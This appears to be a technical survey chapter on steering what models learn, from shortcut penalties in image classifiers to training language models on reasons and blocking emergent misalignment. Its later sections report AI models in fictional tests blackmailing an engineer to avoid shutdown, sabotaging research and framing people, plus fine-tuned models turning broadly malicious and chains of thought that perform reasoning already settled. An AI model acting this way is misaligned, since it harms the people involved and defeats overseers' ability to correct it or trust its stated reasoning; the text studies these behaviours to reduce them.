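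Their main experiment studied a leaf disease of sugar beet. The researchers cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly), and photographed them over five days, collecting 2,410 samples in all. They took both ordinary colour pictures and hyperspectral ones, which record many more wavelengths, including some that people can't see. A network trained on the hyperspectral pictures reached 99% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

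The network's performance was suspiciously good, because many of the infected leaves had no visible symptoms. Heatmaps showed that the network identified infected samples by the agar around the leaf and made little use of the disease spots. The researchers measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. The pattern was therefore real, but it would be useless for diagnosing plants in a field, where there is no agar.

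A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. This made annotation easy, because each picture needed only one mask, covering everything but the leaf. The researchers then retrained the networks, applying the penalty to the last image-processing layer rather than to the pixels. They also tested the hyperspectral networks on pictures whose background they had replaced with a uniform fill.

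| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original pictures | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, filled with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, filled with the average of whole pictures | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, original pictures | 89% | 87% |

The corrected network did slightly worse on the original pictures, as expected, because the answer could still be predicted from the agar there. The tests with a new background are more informative. With one of the replacement backgrounds, the original network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one still scored 82%.

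The correction failed for the colour pictures. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background in every run. They think this is because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths beyond the visible range, which the colour pictures don't include. A penalty can only move a network away from a shortcut if the pictures contain other information it can use.

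They also corrected a neural network trained on five of the PASCAL classes, which had also learned to rely on the tag in horse pictures. After the correction, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, perhaps because the tag also appears in the test pictures and had been helping. Testing the network on horses without the tag would be a better check than the heatmaps.

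### Penalising reliance on a concept

A mask works for a tag in a corner, but it is a clumsy way to deal with something like "water background", which can appear anywhere in a picture and look different every time. Fel and colleagues penalise reliance on the concept inside the network. They split the network at some layer into an encoder, which turns a picture into an activation z, and a readout, which turns z into a score s(z). Training then works as follows:

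1. Collect pictures with and without the concept that are otherwise as similar as possible, such as the same birds over water and over land.
2. Take the difference between the two sets' average activations, scaled to length 1, as the concept direction v.
3. For each training picture, measure how much the score would change if the activation moved slightly along v: ν(z) = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩.
4. Add the average of ν(z)², multiplied by λ, to the task loss.
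5. Recompute v from time to time as the encoder changes.

The method can be worked through by hand when an activation has only two numbers, z₁ for the bird's shape and z₂ for the background. In this example, every waterbird in the training set is over water and has the activation (1, 2), and every landbird is over land and has (−1, −2). The background numbers are larger in magnitude because the background fills more of the picture. The readout is s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, which should be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds.

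All weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly, so they have the same task loss. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4), because every update is a multiple of (1, 2). The concept direction comes from comparing a waterbird over water, (1, 2), with the same bird over land, (1, −2). The difference is (0, 4), so v = (0, 1). The gradient of s is (w₁, w₂), so ν is w₂ and the penalty is λw₂².

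| Weights | Waterbird over water | Waterbird over land | ν² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5), background only | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.4), ordinary training | 1 | −0.6 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0), shape only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training produces a readout that misclassifies a waterbird over land as a landbird. With the penalty, only the readout (1, 0) makes both the task loss and the penalty zero, however small λ is.

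Fel and colleagues also tried other measures of reliance. "Gradient × Input" multiplies ν by the amount of the concept in the activation, ⟨z, v⟩. "Shuffle" replaces that amount with the amount from another picture and measures how much the score changes. In the example, giving a waterbird over water the background of a landbird changes the ordinary readout's score by 1.6 but doesn't change the shape-only readout's score. Fel and colleagues prove that for a linear readout with a fixed encoder, all these penalties lead to the same solutions, as long as some solution can do the task without the concept. The choice of penalty matters more when the readout is nonlinear or the encoder can change.

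### Birds on the wrong background

For the main test, they pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes. All 2,066 training birds were on the background that matched their class, so training on the labels did not favor using the bird over the background. The test set had 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The researchers report worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird class and background. They estimated the background direction from 64 birds shown on both backgrounds, without using the birds' classes.

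They fine-tuned all of DINOv2, a pretrained image network. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. A network that used only the background would have got almost every bird in its worst group wrong, so this one must have used the bird to some extent. Adding the penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three runs. Heatmaps of the network trained with Gradient × Input also moved from the background to the bird, but the accuracy is stronger evidence because the test pictures swap the backgrounds.

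At a middle layer the penalties did somewhat worse, ranging from 85.9% for Gradient × Input to 93.8% for Shuffle. They still beat methods that try to delete the background from the activations. One of these, LEACE, makes the average activations for land and water equal. The background remained detectable from the spread of activations around those averages, and two layers later a linear probe could recover it again.

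When the encoder was fixed, the choice of direction to penalise mattered more than the choice of penalty. Using the difference of averages gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, while using the direction of a trained probe gave about 80%. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the two sets of activations, which may not be the direction in which the activations move when the background changes. If the two directions are 30° apart, a readout with no sensitivity along the probe's direction can still have up to half its sensitivity along the direction of the background change.

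### Why the direction needs updating

A penalty on a fixed direction can fail if the encoder can change, because the encoder can start to represent the background along other directions too. In the two-feature example, suppose the encoder also adds the background to the first number, so that a waterbird over water becomes (2, 2) and the same bird over land becomes (0, −2). A readout with weights (0.5, 0) still fits every training picture, and the penalty along the old direction (0, 1) is still zero, but the waterbird's score drops from 1 to 0 when the background changes from water to land. The difference between the two activations is now (2, 4), so recomputing the direction gives v = (0.45, 0.89). The penalty along v is no longer zero, which reveals that the readout relies on the background.

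In Fel and colleagues' bird experiments, when the direction v was fixed, the background information gradually moved to a new direction in the activations, where the penalty had no effect. They therefore recomputed v every 100 training steps in the main experiments. The right interval depends on how fast the encoder changes. With long intervals, reliance on the background fell sharply after each update but could then grow back. Updating every 50 steps was frequent enough to keep up, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. Their analysis of a simple linear model suggests that the encoder rebuilds the background information at a rate proportional to how strongly it correlates with the remaining errors, so the pressure to rebuild it disappears once the network can do the task without it.

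Even when the direction is updated, the network can reduce the penalty in more than one way. With the plain gradient penalty, information about the background stayed in the activations, but the readout stopped using it. With Gradient × Input, the encoder could also lower the penalty by shrinking ⟨z, v⟩, and land and water pictures of the same class ended up with nearly the same activations. Either result is fine for classifying birds. Erasing the concept would be a problem if the network needed it for something else, or if developers wanted to keep monitoring it with a probe.

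### Rules about dogs and shortcuts in X-rays

The penalty can also apply only under certain conditions. Fel and colleagues trained readouts to recognise English springer spaniels in a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using concepts that a sparse autoencoder had found in another pretrained network. They trained one readout to follow the rule "rely on the tongue when it is visible, otherwise on the ears" by switching the penalties on and off for each picture according to which concepts were active. The heatmaps were consistent with the rule, and so were the readout's responses when the researchers masked parts of the picture. This rule has no practical use, but the experiment shows that the method can control quite precisely what a readout relies on, without anyone marking pixels.

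The chest X-rays are closer to a real use. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, which doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet. To make the problem as hard as possible, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither.

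To find the shortcut automatically, they also trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a network for X-ray images and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. They had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 look at what each feature highlighted and score it from 0 to 10. The model scored how clearly the feature marked a tube or drain in one version, and how likely it was to be a misleading cue of any kind in the other. The second version also found drains, along with heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and black borders.

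The researchers used the highest-scoring features to sort X-rays into those with more and less of the shortcut, then computed concept directions from the difference between the two groups. A set of eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle or because there were several shortcuts. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same readout trained on balanced data, where drains were equally common in both classes, reached 56.0%. Some penalties that used automatically found directions matched or exceeded this.

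These figures are imprecise because the test set had only 25 patients in each group. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and a result of 56% has a standard error of about ten points. That accuracy is also not far above guessing, so even the balanced classifier would be of little use in a hospital. The process was also not fully automatic, because it relied on drain labels. The language model didn't see them, but the researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays from which they computed the directions, and to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

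### Annotation costs and simpler remedies

A long-standing complaint about these methods is that someone has to supply the corrections. In a small artificial task with two equally valid rules, Ross and colleagues had to annotate about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to the other. They needed only 50 when every training batch included some annotated pictures. The sugar-beet masks took little work because one rule covered every picture. Corrections could take much more work where each picture needs its own judgement. Schramowski and colleagues say it is still an open question how many corrections a model needs.

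More seriously, the penalty may improve the heatmap more than the decision, as it did in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be that a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. A network's score could be flat around every training picture and still jump somewhere between a land background and a water background. The gradient penalty would then be close to zero even though the network still used the background. Shuffle makes a full-sized change, so it is harder to satisfy while still using the background. This may be why it did best at the middle layer in the bird experiment.

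Using the heatmap to judge whether the correction worked is also risky. Schramowski and colleagues chose λ for the sugar-beet networks by looking at heatmaps, which come from the same gradients that the penalty changes. The result is convincing because of their tests with replaced backgrounds.

The last objection is that changing the data might work just as well. Schramowski and colleagues compared the two approaches on pictures of clothes with a small patch in one corner, whose shade indicated the label in training but not in the test. Without correction, the network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one counterexample for each training picture, with the patch randomised, raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. Counterexamples make the training set larger, but they work with any model, including those without gradients. In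 Dembinsky and colleagues' comparison, changing the data worked better than the penalties.

In a simple case, using the gradient penalty also amounts to training on counterexamples without having to make them. Fel and colleagues show that for a linear readout with squared error, adding random noise to the activations along v has exactly the same effect as the penalty, with λ equal to half the variance of the noise. Training on activations with the concept shuffled leads to the same solutions too.

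Fel and colleagues argue that the penalty is most useful when the training data contain no counterexamples, because there is then nothing to give extra weight to. Their training set of 2,066 birds has none. However, the method also needs pictures of 64 birds on both backgrounds, and half of those pictures become counterexamples once someone labels them with the bird's class, which takes a few seconds per picture for birds. A developer in this position should probably add the labelled pairs to the training set first, then check whether the penalty improves on that.

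The case for a penalty is stronger when counterexamples are hard to make or find. It is easy to paste a bird onto a different background, but much harder to produce an X-ray of the same patient without the drain. The same paper applies the penalty to a language model that became more sycophantic during training, even though almost none of the individual training examples looked sycophantic.

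## Training language models on explanations they wrote

Language models train on text, so they can train directly on the explanations they write. A heatmap, by contrast, has to be converted into a penalty or a new set of pictures before it can change an image classifier. The reasons a model writes before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, can also help it find the answer. The model produces one token at a time, based on all the text so far, so it can write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does in long division.

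### Keeping the reasons that led to right answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to train a model on reasons without paying people to write thousands of them. (STaR stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner".) They used GPT-J, the model in which Kantamneni and Tegmark later found circles of numbers. Each round of the method has five steps:

1. Show the model a few solved problems with written reasons, then a new problem, and let it write reasons and an answer.
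2. Keep the attempt if the answer is right.
3. If it is wrong, show the problem again with the right answer as a hint, and ask for reasons that lead to it.
4. If the model now reaches the right answer, keep the new reasons but delete the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and use the result to start the next round.

Suppose the problem is 68 + 57. GPT-J works from right to left and writes a line for each column, with the digits of the answer so far and the carry. It might correctly write that 8 + 7 leaves 5 and carries 1, then leave out the carry, add 6 and 5 to get 11, and answer 115. The program compares 115 with the stored answer, 125, and discards the whole attempt, including the correct first line. It then adds 125 to the prompt as a hint, which makes the model more likely to write 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 in the second line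 and answer 125. The program adds this version to the training set without the hint, and training on many like it makes the model more likely to carry the 1 in other sums.

Keeping only the successes is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient is roughly

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ]

where x is the problem, r̂ the written reasons, ŷ the model's answer and y the right one. The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A right answer therefore makes the whole text more likely, reasons included, and nothing in the formula checks the reasons themselves.

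With only solved examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right, while a version trained on 10,000 sums without the column working got 76.3%. The hints made learning faster. Without them, the model had to get good at sums of one length before it improved on the next. Zelikman and colleagues also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as where a king would go to feel safe, and on school mathematics problems.

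| GPT-J | Everyday questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

These scores are low by today's standards, but 72.5% was close to the 73.0% that GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored after training on answers alone.

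The filter works best on arithmetic, because a mistake in the working almost always makes the answer wrong. On a question with five choices, a model can guess right one time in five, whatever reasons it gives. When asked which state has a ridge called Blue Mountain, GPT-J used the hint to write "The answer must be a state with mountains. The answer is Pennsylvania", which passes the filter but doesn't explain why the answer is Pennsylvania.

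In school mathematics, most unusually short solutions were mistakes that happened to give the right answer, but a few were better than the reference solutions. In one problem, a van carries 180 bottles of three kinds, and the driver leaves half of each kind at the first house. The reference solution takes seven steps to work out each kind separately and add them up, while the trained model divided 180 by 2.

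### Teaching a small model with a large model's reasons

The reasons can also come from a different model. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, write answers and reasons for four collections of problems. They then trained much smaller models, called T5, on two tasks at once:

loss = loss on the answers + λ · loss on the reasons

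A tag at the start of the input specifies whether the small model should write the answer or the reasons. When people use the model, they ask only for the answer, so it doesn't need to produce or receive reasons. Lampinen and colleagues' agents similarly learned from explanations by predicting them.

In one example, the owner of a room 11 feet by 15 feet already has 16 square feet of carpet and wants to know how much more to buy. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. PaLM's explanation includes the fact that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn.

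The researchers compared this with training the same small, 220-million-weight model on people's answers alone. The table shows how much of the data the model trained on both answers and reasons needed to beat the version trained on all the answers without reasons.

| Task | Share of the data needed |
|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 12.5% |
| The same task, another collection (ANLI) | 25% |
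| Everyday questions | 75% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 80% |

On one dataset, a T5 model with 770 million weights outperformed PaLM after training with reasons on 80% of the data. The same model trained without reasons struggled to match PaLM even with all of the data.

The comparison is fair in that both sides used the same model and the same human answers. But it doesn't show whether the small model learned from the content of the reasons or would have improved with any extra text to predict. Either way, the reasons don't explain how the small model answers, because it answers without writing them.

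### New habits under reinforcement learning

STaR discards wrong attempts, but later methods learn from them too. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a well-documented case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a base model that had not yet had any fine-tuning on worked solutions. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded attempts whose final answer was right, which it could check by comparing numbers or running code, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between set markers. It then scored each attempt against the others:

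Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all have the correct format, the training method, GRPO, gives each right attempt a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, because DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

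During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In one example, an intermediate version of the model squared both sides of an equation twice and reached an awkward fourth-degree expression. It then wrote "wait" three times, announced an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation.

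Training did not reward rechecking directly, so the model learned to do it more because it helped, or at least because it accompanied right answers. The habit probably came from the base model's training text, which must have included many people correcting themselves. Some of the change also came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum response length at step 8,200, when accuracy and response length both jumped.

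R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### Learning from feedback the model won't have later

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, the problem that Samanta and colleagues tackled with restarts. An error message often contains more information, such as the line that divided by zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this information without a stronger teacher. The model first attempts the question. The training program then adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model re-score its attempt, without writing a new one. Each token gets the score

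A = ln [ p(token | question, feedback, attempt so far) / p(token | question, attempt so far) ]

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is ln(0.125), or about −2.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the probability doesn't change, the score is zero. In one example, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Most tokens scored about zero, and the negative scores were concentrated at the mistake, although the model was never given the corrected code.

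On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt at the same question, it averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%. It did worse than GRPO in biology with both models tested. Much of GRPO's long reasoning may be unnecessary, since this method's responses were up to 11 times shorter.

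Like STaR's hint, the feedback gives the model information in training that it won't have in use. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can work because a model is sometimes better at judging an attempt than at producing one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a method even closer to STaR, in which the model revises its answer after reading a critique and then trains to give the revised answer at the first attempt. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) varies the amount of help, from giving a full solution to naming only the type of problem.

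*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that, with the usual loss functions, training a model to match its own outputs when given extra information is not guaranteed to improve it. One likely problem is that a model that has just read the solution can skip steps it would need without the solution. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) also warns that performance can decline late in training.

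### Training on reasons for good behaviour

Unlike arithmetic problems, most decisions about how to behave have no answer key. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used written reasons to train models for such decisions. The company had found that its models sometimes behaved badly when working as agents in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

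The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which it had behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but the new transcripts contained more discussion of why, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

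Another set of transcripts, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked even better for its size. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, the same as training on 85 million tokens of situations resembling the tests. The advice also led to better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

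The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons, so the drop from 19% to 1% doesn't measure the effect of reasons alone. The comparison between 15% and 3% comes closer, because the transcripts in both sets end in acceptable behaviour, but the extra instructions could have changed the responses in other ways. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say other companies might get different results.

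Anthropic has also proposed training a model on many documents about what its guidelines say and why before training it on examples. The documents are meant to teach the model which principles the examples illustrate, since the examples alone leave this open. For instance, a model that always declines to blackmail engineers could have learned a rule about honesty or only a rule about engineers.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

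Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that a model might pick an answer immediately and then write reasons to justify it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. The first used a probe on the activations of all the tokens so far. The second, "forced answering", made the model choose an answer without reasoning further. The third used a monitor, another language model that judged from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

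On MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe and forced answering could often predict the model's final answer near the start of its reasoning, long before the monitor could. In one case, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", and the probe was over 90% confident from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with lower accuracy and improved together.

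They measured the difference by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor improved as the reasoning went on. For R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so even its reasoning on hard questions was partly performative. Smaller versions of R1 had a smaller gap on MMLU, perhaps because they knew fewer answers in advance.

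A model that chooses its answer early may still give true reasons for it, because it may have relied on a fact that it only writes down later. But the later text did little to produce the answer. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. Boppana and colleagues suggest that models write so much because their training rewards right answers and does little to discourage extra text.

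Boppana and colleagues also tested whether rechecking, the habit R1-Zero had picked up, reflects real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses by R1 on MMLU, the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout. These responses contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The paper's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts seems too strong, since responses that were confident throughout still had them at almost half the rate of the others. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow a change in the probe's reading, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before one, and the pattern depended on the analysis settings.

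### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

The hints in STaR are the best evidence that training can succeed with unfaithful reasons. When GPT-J failed a question, it received the correct answer as a hint and wrote reasons that didn't mention the hint, so none of them accurately described how it got the answer. Adding these reasons to the training data still raised its score on everyday questions from 68.8% to 72.5%. Some of this gain may have come from the extra questions and their correct answers rather than the reasons, because the version with hints trained on 87% of the questions and the version without them on 70%. The rewritten advice that Claude trained on is similar, since it describes a good way to decide rather than how Claude decided.

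Training on wrong reasons may make a model worse. Instead of giving hints, Zelikman and colleagues tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, so that the model would reach more right answers by chance. More of those answers came with bad reasons, and the resulting models were consistently worse than models trained on ordinary attempts without hints. On addition problems, the column-by-column working eventually became meaningless. A higher temperature changes more than the quality of the reasons, so this experiment doesn't isolate their effect. A better test would keep the problems and right answers the same but swap the reasons between problems. Lampinen and colleagues came close to this when they trained agents with explanations from other rooms, and the benefit of the explanations disappeared.

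The explanations a model trains on apparently have to be relevant and mostly sound, but they don't have to be faithful, which would mean describing how the model actually reached its answer. Training can make them faithful afterwards. When GPT-J wrote out the working for 68 + 57 after being shown the answer, the working didn't explain how it had found 125. A later version that writes the same steps to solve a new sum probably depends on them. A researcher could check by changing a carried digit and seeing whether the answer changes.

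Faithfulness matters again when people supervise the model by reading its reasons. R1's discussion of the "New World Order" would do no harm as training data, but a reader would think the model was still weighing four options when it had almost certainly settled on one.

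## Blocking unwanted lessons when language models are fine-tuned

Anthropic added written reasons to Claude's training partly because examples alone don't settle which principle a model will learn from them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehavior is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and training on secure code did not cause it.

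Training on nearly the same insecure code did much less harm when the surrounding text presented it as material for a security course, so the code can't be the whole cause. One explanation is that training examples are evidence about their author. An assistant that hands over unsafe code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, and a model can fit such examples by becoming more careless or malicious in general. Another explanation is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too.

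If the model's activations contain a direction for "careless or malicious author", developers can interfere with it during fine-tuning. One method from 2025 removes the direction, and another from that year adds more of it.

### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues call their method concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT. It starts from one or more directions for the unwanted concept. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it, CAFT removes these directions from the activations both when the model computes its output and when the training program works backward to compute the gradient. For a single direction v of length 1, the new activation is

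z′ = z − ⟨z, v⟩ · v

If z is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), then z′ is (3, 0). The later layers receive only z′, so they can't use the concept along v. The gradient loses the same component during backpropagation, so it doesn't train the earlier layers to represent the concept more strongly along v. The model has to fit the training examples some other way.

Nadaf independently tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was the same, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf took the four main directions of difference in each of four subject areas, including code and sports. The sets from different areas overlapped over 600 times more than random sets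 would.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions throughout training, none were. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the shared directions to a model that had not been trained on bad advice, and up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. This is good evidence that the directions help cause misalignment. Removing them from an already fine-tuned model as it wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

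However, the model that trained without these directions also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Losing the behaviour does little harm here, since it was itself bad advice. Nadaf also points out that the two results are not independent, because both come from the same rating of how aligned the answers are. But CAFT is meant to let a model still learn the task, and this experiment doesn't show that it does.

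Ablation may also cause the model to encode the concept again elsewhere, as the bird classifier did with the background when the penalised direction stayed fixed. A fixed ablation has the same effect in the simple linear network that Fel and colleagues analysed. The old encoding stays frozen, but if the concept could still reduce the network's errors, a new encoding immediately starts to grow along a direction that the readout already uses for legitimate features. Nadaf's model evidently didn't do this, but it might in a longer or harder training run.

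### Adding a trait so that the weights need not learn it

The opposite method uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It is a difference of averages, like the "water background" direction for birds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that finding one requires only a plain-language description of the trait.

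In preventative steering, the training program adds this vector, multiplied by a strength c, to the activations at one layer throughout fine-tuning. Afterwards it stops. It seems odd to make a model more sycophantic in order to keep it from becoming sycophantic, but a small example shows why it can work. Let u be the amount of the trait that the model's own weights produce, and suppose the training examples show the trait at a level of 4. With steering, the loss is

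(u + c − 4)²

and gradient descent stops at u = 4 − c. Without steering, the weights learn the full amount, 4. With c = 4, the steered model already matches the examples, so the gradient is zero and u stays at 0. Once the steering stops, the trait is gone.

Ablation also stops u from changing, but it leaves the model with an error. It holds the trait at 0 while the examples show 4, so the loss stays at 16 unless the model learns the trait another way. Steering removes the error, so training does not push the model to do this.

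The example also implies that steering a model away from a trait during training should backfire. With c = −2, the weights learn a level of 6 to compensate. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt found something similar in a model with 7 billion weights. When they steered away from a persona direction during fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. But they had only one training run for each condition.

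The method is less exact in real models because the program adds the same vector everywhere, while only parts of the training text show the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination (made-up facts), with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The original models scored 4–34% for these traits, and fine-tuning without steering raised the scores to 89–100%. The table gives the scores at strength 3. Its last column shows how often the models trained on hallucinations complied with harmful requests, without steering and at strength 3.

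| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

So steering only partly suppressed the traits, and it barely reduced hallucination in Llama. It had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of factual recall that Boppana and colleagues also used, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths for any one model and trait.

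The change in the last column was much larger than the change in the trait itself. Steering may have improved refusals mostly by repairing damage that fine-tuning on hallucinations had apparently caused. With sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and less consistent, and in Llama, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, developers who checked only MMLU and the trait would have missed the effect on refusals.

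### Comparing the methods on mixed lessons

Riché and colleagues paired a trait that the model should learn with a separate one that it should not, to make the test fairer than one in which the narrow and broad lessons are both bad. In one of their nine set-ups, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on dangerous advice about extreme sports that a language model had translated into French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

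They also tested inoculation prompting, which works like preventative steering but uses words. During training, developers prompt the model to behave badly, so the bad behaviour in the examples is only following instructions. They remove the prompt after training. Averaged over the nine set-ups, inoculation prompting and preventative steering balanced keeping the good trait and suppressing the bad one better than CAFT did. The results varied a lot between set-ups, and the averages had wide margins of error.

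The researchers' own method replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train one adapter on the bad trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first adapter. This method suppressed the bad trait more strongly than the older methods but also kept less of the good one. Variants that adjusted the first adapter's strength during training gave a different balance between the two. As a control, a frozen adapter of the same size with random weights gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, and one trained on an unrelated trait helped a little. This supports the explanation that such methods work by supplying the trait, not just by disturbing training. The adapter trained on the bad trait also lowered the loss at the start of training, as this explanation predicts.

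Prompts can't elicit a behaviour that the model refuses to show or hasn't yet learned, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher. Preventative steering worked in two of three set-ups of this kind. Inoculation prompting can also leave the model with bad behaviour that reappears when it is given a prompt similar to the training prompt. In some models, the behaviour came back even when the prompt said the opposite of the training prompt, for example that the assistant was *not* malicious or evil.

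### Finding out what the data will teach

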